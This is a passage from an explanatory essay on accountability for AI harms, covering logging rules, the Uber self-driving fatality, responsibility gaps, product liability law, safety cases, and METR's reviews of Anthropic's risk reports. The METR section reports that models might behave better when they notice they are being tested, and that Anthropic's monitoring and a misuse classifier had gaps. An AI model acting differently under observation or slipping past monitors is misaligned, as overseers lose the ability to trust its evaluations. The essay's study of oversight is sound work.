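The forward trail can therefore last more than nine years longer than the backward one. Six months may be enough for a wrong vasopressor dose, whose effects appear within minutes, but it is far too short for a missed cancer.

The Act is more specific about systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric features. Their logs must record at least when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, the input data that led to a match, and who verified the result. These records help someone whom the police wrongly stop. The Act doesn't require a record of the image when the software finds no match, which protects passers-by but makes it harder to investigate why the system missed a suspect.

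That compromise reflects a wider conflict between the needs of investigators and European data protection law. Investigators would like complete records, because nobody knows in advance which details will matter, but the law requires organisations to collect only the personal data they need and to delete it when they no longer need it.

In a copyright lawsuit against OpenAI, a court temporarily put preserving evidence ahead of deleting users' chats. The New York Times and other publishers were suing the company and feared that evidence was disappearing. In May 2025 a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had deleted themselves, which OpenAI normally erased within 30 days. The order covered ordinary users with no connection to the case but exempted business customers whose contracts already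 barred OpenAI from storing their data. OpenAI objected and lost in June. In October the court ended the general duty to preserve new chats, effective 26 September, but the logs already saved remained available for the lawsuit.

The order protected evidence for one dispute by suspending a promise to a very large number of people. Organisations can avoid some of this by setting different periods for different records. Model versions, configurations and test results contain little about individuals, so a hospital can keep them for years. It can delete the full text of routine exchanges much sooner and keep only a hash of each. If the patient or another department still has a copy, the hash will show whether that copy is genuine. (A hash of something very short gives little protection, because an outsider can try every likely answer until one matches.)

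The hospital would also freeze the complete record as soon as anyone reported a harm. A freeze can't recover records the hospital has already deleted, so how long it keeps them should depend on how long the harm usually takes to come to light. That might be a few weeks for a vasopressor and several years for a cancer scan.

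## Who must answer when an AI system causes harm?

Good logs might show that a doctor cut a patient's dose two minutes after the software recommended it, and that the software was using a faulty blood pressure reading. To decide whether the doctor should have noticed the fault, whether the hospital should have bought a different tool, or who should compensate the patient, investigators would also need to know what each person was supposed to do, what they could have known and what the law requires.

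Accident investigators often deliberately avoid deciding who must answer for harm. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the American agency that investigates transport accidents, took 20 months to report on the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) names a probable cause and several contributing factors. But the NTSB does not assign fault or blame, and American law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages. These limits presumably make people more willing to talk to investigators, but someone else then has to decide who must answer for the death.

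### Four kinds of responsibility

Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) separate four senses of "responsible" in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, adapted from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. To see how these senses differ, suppose a pharmacy mislabels a bottle, and a nurse who follows every procedure gives a patient ten times the right dose.

Someone has causal responsibility for an outcome if they were a cause of it, even a minor one. Porter and colleagues suggest a test called NESS, which counts something as a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of conditions that was sufficient for the outcome. The label and the injection together were enough to produce the overdose, but neither would have been enough alone, so the pharmacy and the nurse were both causes.

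Role responsibility covers the tasks, moral duties and legal duties that come with a position. The pharmacy's role was to label the bottle correctly, and the nurse's was to read the label. Porter and colleagues think a role is appropriate if it is clear, suits the context, can be done in practice with the support available, and doesn't conflict with the person's other duties. An engineer's role fails the last condition if a manager insists on a delivery date whatever the safety tests show.

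Legal liability means that a court can punish someone or make them pay compensation. In the common law systems of most English-speaking countries, a crime generally requires both a prohibited act and a guilty state of mind, such as intention or recklessness. A claim for compensation usually relies on negligence, which has four conditions: the defendant owed the victim a duty of care, the defendant breached that duty, the breach caused harm, and the harm was within the scope of the duty. The pharmacy probably meets all four conditions, but the nurse took reasonable care and so did not breach a duty.

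Moral responsibility comes in two degrees. It is fair to ask people to explain an outcome if they helped to cause it, could practically have chosen not to, and could reasonably have foreseen it. They deserve blame only if they also fell short of a moral duty, or of the care that people can expect from one another. The nurse could not have foreseen the overdose, so doesn't deserve blame for it.

On this account, an AI system can cause harm and can have tasks, but it can't be liable, because it isn't a legal person, or blameworthy, because it can't choose to act differently. A company can be both liable and blameworthy. A spokesman who says the algorithm was responsible has named a cause of the harm, but not who must answer for it.

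### The death of Elaine Herzberg

Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a stretch of road four lanes wide at night, away from any crosswalk. The car was driving itself at about 45 miles per hour, with one safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, at the wheel.

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 | Vasquez looked down |
| 5.6 | The software detected Herzberg about 350 feet ahead |
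| 5.6 to 1.2 | It classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and ignored her earlier positions each time the label changed |
| 3.9 | The car came out of a bend, and an attentive driver could have seen her |
| 1.2 | The software recognised that a crash was imminent but, by design, held off braking for a second |
| About 1 | Vasquez looked up |
| 0.02 | She began to steer, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour |

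The NTSB named the safety driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. She had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. Her lawyers said the show was on another phone and she was reading work messages, according to Newsday (2023). An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and avoid the crash.

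Vasquez was clearly a cause, and her role was clear, but it is less certain whether that role was achievable. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* asks whether anyone can reasonably be expected to respond instantly in such a situation. She had longer than an instant, though, so I think the harder demand was to stay alert when she rarely had to intervene, which the NTSB agrees people do very poorly. Even so, she could have put the phone away and foreseen the danger, so she deserves some of the blame. Prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

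Uber had made her job harder. Five months before the crash, it had stopped putting a second operator in each car. It had cameras pointing at its drivers but rarely reviewed the video, and it had no safety division or corporate safety plan. It had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking because the Volvo's radar and Uber's might interfere with each other. In a track test that recreated the crash, an ordinary Volvo of the same model either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

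Uber meets the conditions for moral blame more easily than its driver does. It could have foreseen the danger. Its operators had reported people crossing roads away from crosswalks, and its own training covered such pedestrians, but its software could not anticipate them. Uber could also have acted differently, since after the crash it changed the frequency of its radars so that the Volvo's braking system could stay on. Yet Polk (2019), the county attorney who reviewed the case, wrote in a letter that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for the company, and gave no reasons. Uber settled with Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash, on undisclosed terms (Fortune, 2018).

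Engineers designed the software to wait a second before braking hard, and not to brake hard if doing so could make a crash less severe but not prevent it. The NTSB accepted that the delay could make technical sense because a system under development produces false alarms, but found that the combination made testing more dangerous. The engineers had a role in the death, but blame depends on what each of them knew and could change. An engineer who had argued for keeping the Volvo's automatic braking on, and lost, would deserve little or no blame. The NTSB's findings concern the company, not individual engineers, and prosecutors charged none of them.

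Arizona let companies test self-driving cars with a driver aboard without applying for approval, whereas California required a permit and trained operators. The NTSB listed Arizona's insufficient oversight as a contributing factor in the crash. The causal link is weaker here, because a review would have prevented the death only if officials had noticed the missing safeguards and insisted on them. Before the crash, the governor's chief of staff had told Phoenix New Times that the state would probably not be liable if a self-driving car killed someone. Herzberg's husband and daughter sued Arizona and Tempe on the first anniversary of her death, KTAR reported.

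The NTSB also listed Herzberg's decision to cross there, possibly under the influence of drugs, as a contributing factor. Her decision doesn't excuse anyone whose job was to prepare for pedestrians who cross in the wrong place.

### Can nobody be to blame?

Uber's failures were fairly ordinary ones, which investigators could explain and the company could have prevented. Philosophers have worried more about cases in which everyone was careful. Suppose a well-tested driverless taxi hits a child who is carrying a mirror, because its neural network took the reflection for open road. The argument that nobody is to blame runs as follows:

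1. People deserve blame for a harm only if they had enough control over what caused it and could reasonably have foreseen it.
2. Nobody had enough control over the taxi's decision, because it came from what the network had learned and not from an instruction that somebody wrote.
3. Nobody could have foreseen the decision, because streets are too varied to test in full and the network is too complex to follow.
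4. The taxi can't deserve blame, because it isn't a moral agent.
5. Therefore nobody deserves blame.

In 2004, Andreas Matthias used the term "responsibility gap" for a growing class of cases in which "nobody has enough control over the machine's actions". Porter, Habli and colleagues (2018) point out in *The Moral Responsibility Gap and the Increasing Autonomy of Systems* that all delegation creates some gap, since a human assistant may also act against our wishes. They think autonomous systems widen the gap substantially, especially systems that keep learning in use. Two cars of the same model may then behave differently, and engineers may be unable to tell a design error from a learning error.

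One reply is that people control the decision to deploy. The taxi company could not have predicted the mirror, but it knew that its cars would occasionally make strange mistakes, and it chose to put them on the road. Similarly, someone who lets an untrained dog loose in a playground is responsible if it bites a child, even if they couldn't have predicted which one. Burton and colleagues also note that negligent ignorance is no excuse.

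This argument works well against a careless company. It is less convincing against a careful one whose taxis injure far fewer people than human drivers do, because deploying them may have been the right decision. Perhaps nobody deserves blame in that case, as with a rare reaction to a good vaccine. The family would still have a strong claim to an explanation and compensation.

Responsibility can also be shared. The argument seems to require one person with enough control, but the people who chose the training data, set the launch date and approved the streets may have had enough between them. The company can then be answerable for what its staff did together. However, if they all took reasonable care, there is still no blame to share. Saying that everyone is responsible can also become a way to avoid holding anyone responsible.

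Somebody can also accept responsibility in advance, as named individuals already do for safety decisions in British defence projects. The philosophers Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens have suggested that a senior officer could agree to answer for what an autonomous weapon does. That officer would have a strong reason to check the weapon first, and victims would know whom to ask. But agreeing to take the blame doesn't make someone deserve it. A company might also give the role to somebody junior who has no power to stop a launch, in which case the role would fail Porter and colleagues' test of being achievable.

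Burton and colleagues would prefer to give designers more control. Before release, a team of engineers, lawyers and people who know the setting would use reflective equilibrium, as PRAISE does, to decide what the system should do in borderline cases. Burton and colleagues acknowledge that this addresses only the part of the gap that arises during design. It helps with the cases the team thinks of, which probably don't include the mirror.

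### Blame that goes missing, and blame that lands on one person

The problem of many hands differs from a responsibility gap, although in both cases nobody ends up answering for the harm. With many hands, some people may deserve blame, but so many contributed that it is very hard to work out who. A wrong dose might involve a labelling firm, a model developer, a vendor, a hospital manager and a doctor. If three of them were careless, better records could help to identify them. In the mirror crash, if everyone had been careful, there would be no culprit to identify, however good the records.

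Madeleine Clare Elish's term "moral crumple zone" describes a person who absorbs the blame for the failure of a whole system, much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. This person is usually the operator nearest the accident, because everyone can see that the operator failed to step in, while the decisions that made stepping in difficult are out of sight.

A liability sink is a person who absorbs the legal consequences when an AI system causes harm. Tom Lawton and colleagues worry about clinicians who follow wrong advice from software and are then sued. Porter and colleagues explain that the nearest person is often the easiest to sue.

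Blame and liability don't always fall on the same person. A nurse whom the newspapers denounce is a moral crumple zone, but not a liability sink if the hospital pays the claim. The reverse is true of a doctor who has to pay for a software error that the public never hears about. Uber's safety driver was arguably both a moral crumple zone and a liability sink. Porter and colleagues accept that she was negligent, but object that she alone carried criminal liability for a crash to which engineering failures also contributed.

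One proposal would protect doctors by having hospitals use only AI tools that present information, without recommending a treatment, until product liability law improves. But patients would lose any benefit from the recommendations, and the restriction wouldn't help much if the tool presented the wrong information, so changing the law looks like the better remedy.

### Who pays the patient?

Burton and colleagues describe a liability gap, in which the victim bears the loss because the usual conditions for compensation aren't met. If a doctor negligently orders the wrong dose, the hospital has to pay for its employee's mistake even if the hospital did nothing wrong, a rule called vicarious liability. Software can't be negligent in law, so if it recommends the wrong dose and the doctor reasonably relies on it, the patient loses that claim. An employer can therefore reduce its liability by replacing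 staff with machines, even if the machines are less safe.

The patient could instead try to claim against the manufacturer under Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987, which doesn't require proof that the manufacturer was at fault. But Burton and colleagues identify several obstacles. The Act probably doesn't cover software supplied without a physical medium, and the patient must prove that the product was defective. The manufacturer also isn't liable if the defect arose after the sale, or if the scientific knowledge of the time would not have revealed it.

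The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) removes many of these obstacles. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. It covers only products that companies place on the market or put into service after that date, so a tool already in use on a ward by then generally stays under the old rules. If a country misses the deadline, a patient there can't rely on the directive itself to sue a private company.

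The main changes are:

- Software is a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and an AI developer can be liable as its manufacturer.
- A manufacturer can be liable for a defect that appears after the sale if it comes from software or updates under the manufacturer's control, or from the lack of a necessary safety update.
- A patient with a plausible case can ask a court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence.
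- The court presumes a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose that evidence, if the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the patient has to show only that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely.

The manufacturer can still rebut these presumptions, but they give it a good reason to keep records and hand them over, because it may lose the case if it refuses.

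According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, the disclosure rule applies only to evidence at the manufacturer's disposal. If the vendor lawfully deleted the AI system's logs after six months, it has no logs to hand over, and the patient may have to rely on the rule about excessive difficulty. The presumption based on safety rules may also be less useful at first, because the EU has postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. Medical device rules still apply.

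The directive closes much of the liability gap for people injured by defective software, including those with medically recognised psychological harm. It covers some damage to property and data, but not discrimination, invasions of privacy or purely financial losses. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) gives the example of the bank JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear the losses caused by its AI agent. Someone who loses their savings to an agent's mistake would therefore need another basis for a claim.

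The directive doesn't close the responsibility gap either, because a company can have to pay without deserving blame. Even payment isn't certain in the mirror case. The family would need to establish a defect, possibly with the help of a presumption, and the taxi's manufacturer could still argue that nobody could have discovered the defect at the time, unless the country has removed that defence.

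### The European law that never arrived

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for cases where victims must prove fault. It would have allowed courts to order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, to presume that a defendant's fault had caused what the AI system did. This could have helped a job applicant rejected by a recruitment tool because of their ethnicity. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, so such an applicant has to rely on existing discrimination, data protection and national liability law.

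European politicians are still arguing about whether to bring it back. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses the gaps it left with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, and asks who is responsible when AI agents cause harm during testing, before their commercial release. In *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that lawmakers were split in October. One Green member said, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative." Product liability law already covers exploding chargers, so the stronger argument for a new law comes from harms that law leaves out, such as the rejected job application.

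### Insurers, drivers and hospitals

Britain, which has left the EU, has its own rules for driverless cars. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer compensates people injured by an insured car that was driving itself, so victims don't have to work out how the software failed first. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. This closes the liability gap for those crashes, but only if the government has officially recognised the car as able to drive itself.

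Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person behind the wheel of an authorised car is generally immune from prosecution for the way it drives when it is driving itself, though they must still take over when the car properly signals them to. The company responsible for the car answers to the regulator for its driving, and hiding safety information from the regulator can be a crime. The Act depends on detailed regulations, and in 2025 ministers expected it to be fully in force in the second half of 2027.

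Once the immunity applies, it should stop ordinary users from becoming liability sinks, although newspapers may still blame them. It would not protect someone in the position of Uber's safety driver, because a test car that needs constant supervision doesn't qualify as self-driving under the Act. The supervisor therefore remains legally responsible for watching the road.

Neither Act helps a hospital patient, and the European directive generally gives the patient a claim against the vendor, not the hospital. Burton and colleagues propose filling this gap with a new form of vicarious liability. The law would treat software as an employee only to make the organisation that uses it pay for harm. The hospital would then face the same liability whether the mistake came from a doctor or the software, so it would have no legal incentive to choose the more dangerous of the two.

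A hospital's inability to inspect a vendor's neural network shouldn't excuse it from liability, because it already pays for the negligence of doctors whose brains it can't inspect. It can also choose which tool to buy, and it can refuse to sign a contract that doesn't let it recover its costs from the vendor.

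## Does assurance make AI deployments safer?

Unlike compensation, assurance is supposed to prevent injuries. A safety case requires people to explain why a machine is safe, but hardly anyone has measured whether this makes them notice when it isn't. Safety cases have spread from industry to industry mainly because the idea sounds sensible.

In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Leveson looked for data on the effects of safety cases, but most of the papers she found offered only opinions about them or advice on writing them. For *Understanding What It Means for Assurance Cases to "Work"* (2017), a NASA study, Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill reviewed more than 50 sources and interviewed nearly a dozen practitioners. They identified seven claimed benefits, supported largely by experience and expert opinion. Graydon and Holloway (2017), also at NASA, examined methods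 for calculating how much confidence a safety argument deserves. The inventors of these methods had usually offered one example with a plausible result, and Graydon and Holloway found other examples with implausible results. There is even less evidence for AI, and PRAISE has hardly any worked cases.

Accident records seldom settle whether assurance makes systems safer. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore installations in the early 1990s and has had no offshore disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha since. But it had only one in the 20 or so years before, and even if that rate had not changed, there would be about a one in five chance of seeing none in 33 years.

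American submarines have a more convincing record. Between 1915 and 1963 the US Navy lost 16 of them to causes other than combat, or one every three years. It then set up SUBSAFE, a programme in which inspectors check the design, materials and workmanship of everything that keeps the water out. The only submarine lost at sea since then is the Scorpion, which the Navy had not fully certified. Luck can't explain that, though better designs may explain part of it. But SUBSAFE is closer to a strict set of rules, with inspectors who can withhold a certificate, than to a British safety case. Its record therefore shows that assurance can work, but not that written arguments do.

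### The Nimrod safety case

Leveson's main objection to safety cases is confirmation bias, the habit of looking for evidence that supports what one already believes. Engineers asked to show that their own system is safe will collect reasons to think so and interpret doubtful results in its favor. They would look for different evidence if they were asked to find out how the system could kill someone.

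The standard example is the RAF Nimrod that caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, minutes after refuelling in the air. Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) concluded that fuel had probably reached a hot air pipe, a danger that had been in the design for decades. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had finished a safety case for the aircraft the year before the fire. Haddon-Cave called it "a lamentable job from start to finish". The people who prepared it assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for more than 30 years, and they treated the work as a paper exercise. BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified, but gave its customer the impression that the job was complete.

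Defenders reply that this was a bad safety case, and that a good one would have saved the crew. Haddon-Cave agrees on the second point. He wanted to keep the method but make the documents shorter and rename them "risk cases", so that writers would start from the dangers. Feakins and colleagues note that the Ministry of Defence considered that idea and rejected it. In 2008, Tim Kelly, one of the method's leading developers, had already described several ways safety cases can go wrong, including becoming "shelf-ware" that nobody opens after approval.

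That reply is only partly convincing. If ordinary organisations often produce bad safety cases, that counts against the method too, just as a drug that patients often take incorrectly does less good than laboratory results suggest.

*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* recommends an approach called Assurance 2.0, in which the people writing an assurance case must look for defeaters, which are specific reasons why a claim might be false, and answer each one in writing. The people who wrote the Nimrod aircraft's safety case would have had to ask what happens if fuel escapes during refuelling. Looking for defeaters ought to reduce confirmation bias, but people who want a project to go ahead can also choose weak ones that are easy to answer.

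According to *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, no modern airliner has crashed because its builders failed to check the software against its safety requirements. All the failures, including those in the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, trace back to the requirements themselves, or to the hazard analysis and organisations behind them. A safety case based mostly on test results mainly shows that the software meets its requirements, which is rarely where aircraft fail. This record suggests that assurance effort should go into the requirements, the hazard analysis and the organisations responsible for them.

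### What would a fair test look like?

The evidence for rules and checklists is no better than that for safety cases, so a fair test would compare the two approaches instead of testing safety cases alone.

One version could take place in an office, where researchers would give 40 teams the design of an imaginary product containing ten planted hazards. Half the teams would write a safety case, half would follow a checklist, and all would have the same number of hours. Reviewers who didn't know which method a team had used would count the hazards it found. This study would be cheap, but it would show only which hazards engineers notice, not how a company responds to them under a deadline.

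A trial in real use is harder but possible. Suppose 60 hospitals are about to buy the ward tool, and each would normally have five serious incidents a year while using it. Half the hospitals, chosen at random, must produce a safety case before switching the tool on, while the others spend the same money on extra testing and training. If safety cases prevent 30% of the incidents, the first group would have about 105 in a year and the second 150. The trial would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting that difference. It would need more hospitals if they differed greatly from one another. Outsiders would also have to count the incidents, because a hospital that has just written a safety case may report more of them.

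No such trial could measure protection against an event that might happen once in 50 years. For the worst risks from advanced AI, people will have to judge assurance by whether it finds faults and changes decisions, and some evidence of that kind exists.

### Hiring tools in New York

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, covers software that scores or screens job applicants. An employer who uses such a tool must get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and tell applicants about the tool. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group by dividing its selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate. If a tool selects 30% of men and 20% of women, the ratio for women is 0.67. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish that figure and keep using the tool.

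In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. The students found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The researchers couldn't tell how many of the other employers had broken the law, because it applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An employer that hasn't published an audit may have no tool, may consider its tool exempt, or may have an audit it doesn't want to publish.

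Enforcement was little better. State auditors examined the city's work from July 2023 to June 2025, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The city's consumer and worker protection department had found one possible breach among 32 companies. The state's auditors reviewed the same number and found 17, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The auditors called the enforcement "ineffective", for reasons that include mishandled complaints and inaccurate reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Complaints are a poor trigger for investigations in any case, because applicants rejected by a hidden tool have no way of knowing they have something to complain about. The city has accepted most of the auditors' 13 recommendations.

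New York's law shows how easily employers can avoid a requirement to publish bias audits by deciding that they are exempt. It doesn't show that the audits don't work. Nobody has compared hiring there before and after the law, and with so few audits made public, there would be little effect to find.

### Amsterdam stops its fraud model

Amsterdam did nearly everything that critics of welfare algorithms ask for. *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (Guo, Geiger and Braun, 2025) describes Smart Check, a model the city wanted to use to pick out which welfare applications its staff should investigate for fraud or error. The city chose a type of model whose reasoning people can inspect, and gave it 15 characteristics of each applicant, such as assets and earlier benefits, but not gender, nationality or age. It brought in outside consultants and academics, and consulted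 a council of welfare recipients and their advocates, who opposed the project.

The developers trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. In their first tests, it wrongly flagged migrants more often than other applicants, even though nationality was not one of its inputs. They then reweighted the training data, counting some past cases more heavily than others, which largely removed the gap on the old data.

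In 2023 the city tried the corrected model for three months on nearly 1,600 new applications. Its bias had reversed, and it now wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. It also flagged more people than caseworkers did, and was no better at choosing those who needed investigating. The city ended the project that November. It had spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for the consultants.

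Three months of applications include few people from any one group, so part of the reversal may be chance. A likelier cause is that the correction was fitted to past cases that caseworkers had chosen to investigate. Those cases were not representative, so there was no particular reason to expect the correction to work for new applicants.

This is the clearest success for assurance in this area, although it produced no useful tool. The corrected model had passed reviews and tests on old data, and only the live pilot revealed the problem. The pilot mattered because the city had kept the option of stopping and its politicians were willing to use it. A private vendor that had already spent €535,000 and had a customer waiting might have reweighted the data again and carried on. Stopping also carried risk for applicants, because it left the choice to caseworkers, who can be biased too.

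### METR and Anthropic's risk report

Amsterdam could measure Smart Check's mistakes within three months. But developers of the most advanced models make claims about disasters that have not happened, so an outsider has to judge the developers' reasoning because there are no outcomes to measure.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is the company's second report on the catastrophic risks from its models. Its chapter on misalignment, in which models pursue goals their developers did not intend, is structured much like a safety case and rests on eight claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. Others are that severe unnoticed misalignment is very unlikely and that safeguards would probably stop much of the harm. Anthropic rated the overall risk "low", up from "very low" in its previous report.

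METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's Risk Report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mostly because they thought the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put much less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

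The two parties therefore agreed on the conclusion but disagreed about most of the reasons for it. This matters for the next model because an argument based on limited capability weakens with every release, whereas one based on good safeguards might still hold.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. They could judge whether the evidence supported the claims, but not whether Anthropic had gathered it properly. Still, the internal version contained examples missing from the public one, and these led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut parts of it, but did neither.

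METR has now done this several times, with varying access:

- In October 2025 it had drafts, internal material, written answers and staff interviews. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk was low.
- In March 2026 METR (2026) questioned the strength of some of the reasoning in a later report, and warned that models might have behaved better in tests because they noticed they were being tested.
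- In May METR (2026) rejected the support for a claim that the risk from models automating research was very low. The claim relied mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic employees, and METR (2026) pointed to its own research on how badly calibrated such answers tend to be.
- In November it returned to the same subject with far more access. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the risk in July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

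In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that it might help other developers move faster. METR could still state its main conclusions and say what kind of evidence was missing. Greater access gave METR much richer evidence in November than the thin body it had in October, but readers could no longer see everything it wrote and had to take its word about that evidence.

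### Who checks the checkers?

The Nimrod also had an independent adviser, QinetiQ, which the Ministry of Defence hired to check the safety case. Haddon-Cave found that QinetiQ had supported BAE Systems' work without reading the reports, so using a separate company as the assessor does not guarantee a thorough check.

Assessors' leniency is usually explained by money. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a relevant experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. The researchers randomly chose about half of 473 factories to follow new rules for two years. Those factories got randomly assigned auditors, who were paid a fixed fee from a central fund, and other inspectors repeated some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely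 to falsely report that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories polluted less. Because the rules changed together, the experiment can't show how much of the effect was due to payment alone. Measuring smoke is also easier than judging a model's intentions. The experiment is still better evidence than anything in AI assurance, where the party being assessed normally chooses and pays the assessor.

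METR is a partial exception. Its policy as of 2025 was to take no money from developers for evaluations, although it accepted free use of their models. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because rules for financial auditors would probably force METR to withdraw, it has too few people, and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. Gyges is criticizing a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI companies give outside evaluators access like an employee's, as banks do with government supervisors.

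METR's published criticism, especially its May 2026 review, is hard to reconcile with the idea that it simply does what Anthropic wants. The objection that METR lacks authority is stronger. A bank supervisor works for the state and can impose penalties, while METR can only publish its findings, and sometimes only those the company allows.

Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks assurance could rely more on publication. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that talk of "verifying" companies' safety claims is premature because the claims are too vague to prove or disprove. She would have evaluators investigate open questions and publish as much of the raw evidence as they can. Other companies could then copy what works, outside scientists could reach their own conclusions, and everyone could see which evaluators were competent and which were too friendly. The redactions six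 weeks later show how much a company can limit what is published when the evidence is also a trade secret.

Professional standards are at an early stage, and for now more or less anyone can call themselves an AI auditor. Companies can get a certificate for how they manage AI under the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, and since 2025 ISO/IEC 42006 has set requirements for the bodies that issue those certificates. Neither standard establishes whether a particular product is safe. The UK Government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) set out plans for a consortium to write a code of ethics and a list of skills for assessors, with certification or registration of individuals to follow.

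European law was going to create demand for better ones, but the Digital Omnibus has delayed it:

| High-risk systems | Examples | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those the AI Act lists by use | Hiring, credit, access to welfare, biometric identification | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that already need safety approval | Medical devices, lifts, toys | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

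The delay covers the duties to manage risks, check training data, keep logs and documentation, provide for human oversight and assess the system before sale. Lawmakers wanted standards bodies to have time to finish the technical standards companies are supposed to follow. Even after December 2027, most providers in the first row will assess themselves, and outside bodies will be required mainly for some biometric systems. The ward tool would usually belong in the second row, where medical device law already requires an outside assessor in many cases.

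### Arguments that can fail while the system runs

Even with better assessors, the safety arguments themselves would need to improve. Feakins and colleagues point out that AI researchers justify safety cases by their use in nuclear power and aviation, which is a good reason only if AI safety cases use the same methods. They find that some of those methods are missing. In one published template, for example, test results directly support the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, with no argument for why those tests are enough.

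Feakins and colleagues want assurance work to begin before training. A developer worried about biological weapons would consider removing some material from the training data, and a developer considering a new design would first ask whether it would make the model's reasoning harder to read. They also think arguments about a company's culture matter more as models become more powerful, disputing other researchers' suggestion that such arguments are relevant only to less capable systems. The Nimrod aircraft's safety case failed because of how people worked, which supports their view.

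Their proposals may answer an objection from Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks that writing safety cases harms developers' judgement and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. If developers build the case from evidence they gather throughout development, writing the case and gathering evidence are the same activity. But this is an argument about good practice from people who know the older industries well, and data on results are still missing.

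In *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), Cârlan, Gomez and colleagues propose linking the claims in a safety case to indicators measured from live data, so that a bad reading alerts the people responsible for the claim it undermines. For the ward tool, one claim might be that it misses no more than 20% of deteriorating patients. If 100 patients deteriorate each month, the hospital could set the alert to go off at 28 missed patients. A tool that still met the claim would set it off by chance about once in 29 months. If the true miss rate rose to 30%, the alert would have a 70% chance of going off in the first month.

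According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's report, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier meant to guard against chemical and biological misuse. The company had not noticed the gap earlier and had to revise its past rating of that risk. A simple indicator, such as the share of conversations the classifier had checked, might have exposed the gap within days.

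Live indicators cover only what their designers thought to measure, so they would not have revealed the Nimrod's hot pipe. They also depend on information that organisations may not collect, such as which patients the ward tool missed. An alert that goes to the vendor's sales team does little good, so the hospital should write down in advance which reading means the tool must be switched off, and name the person who has to do it.
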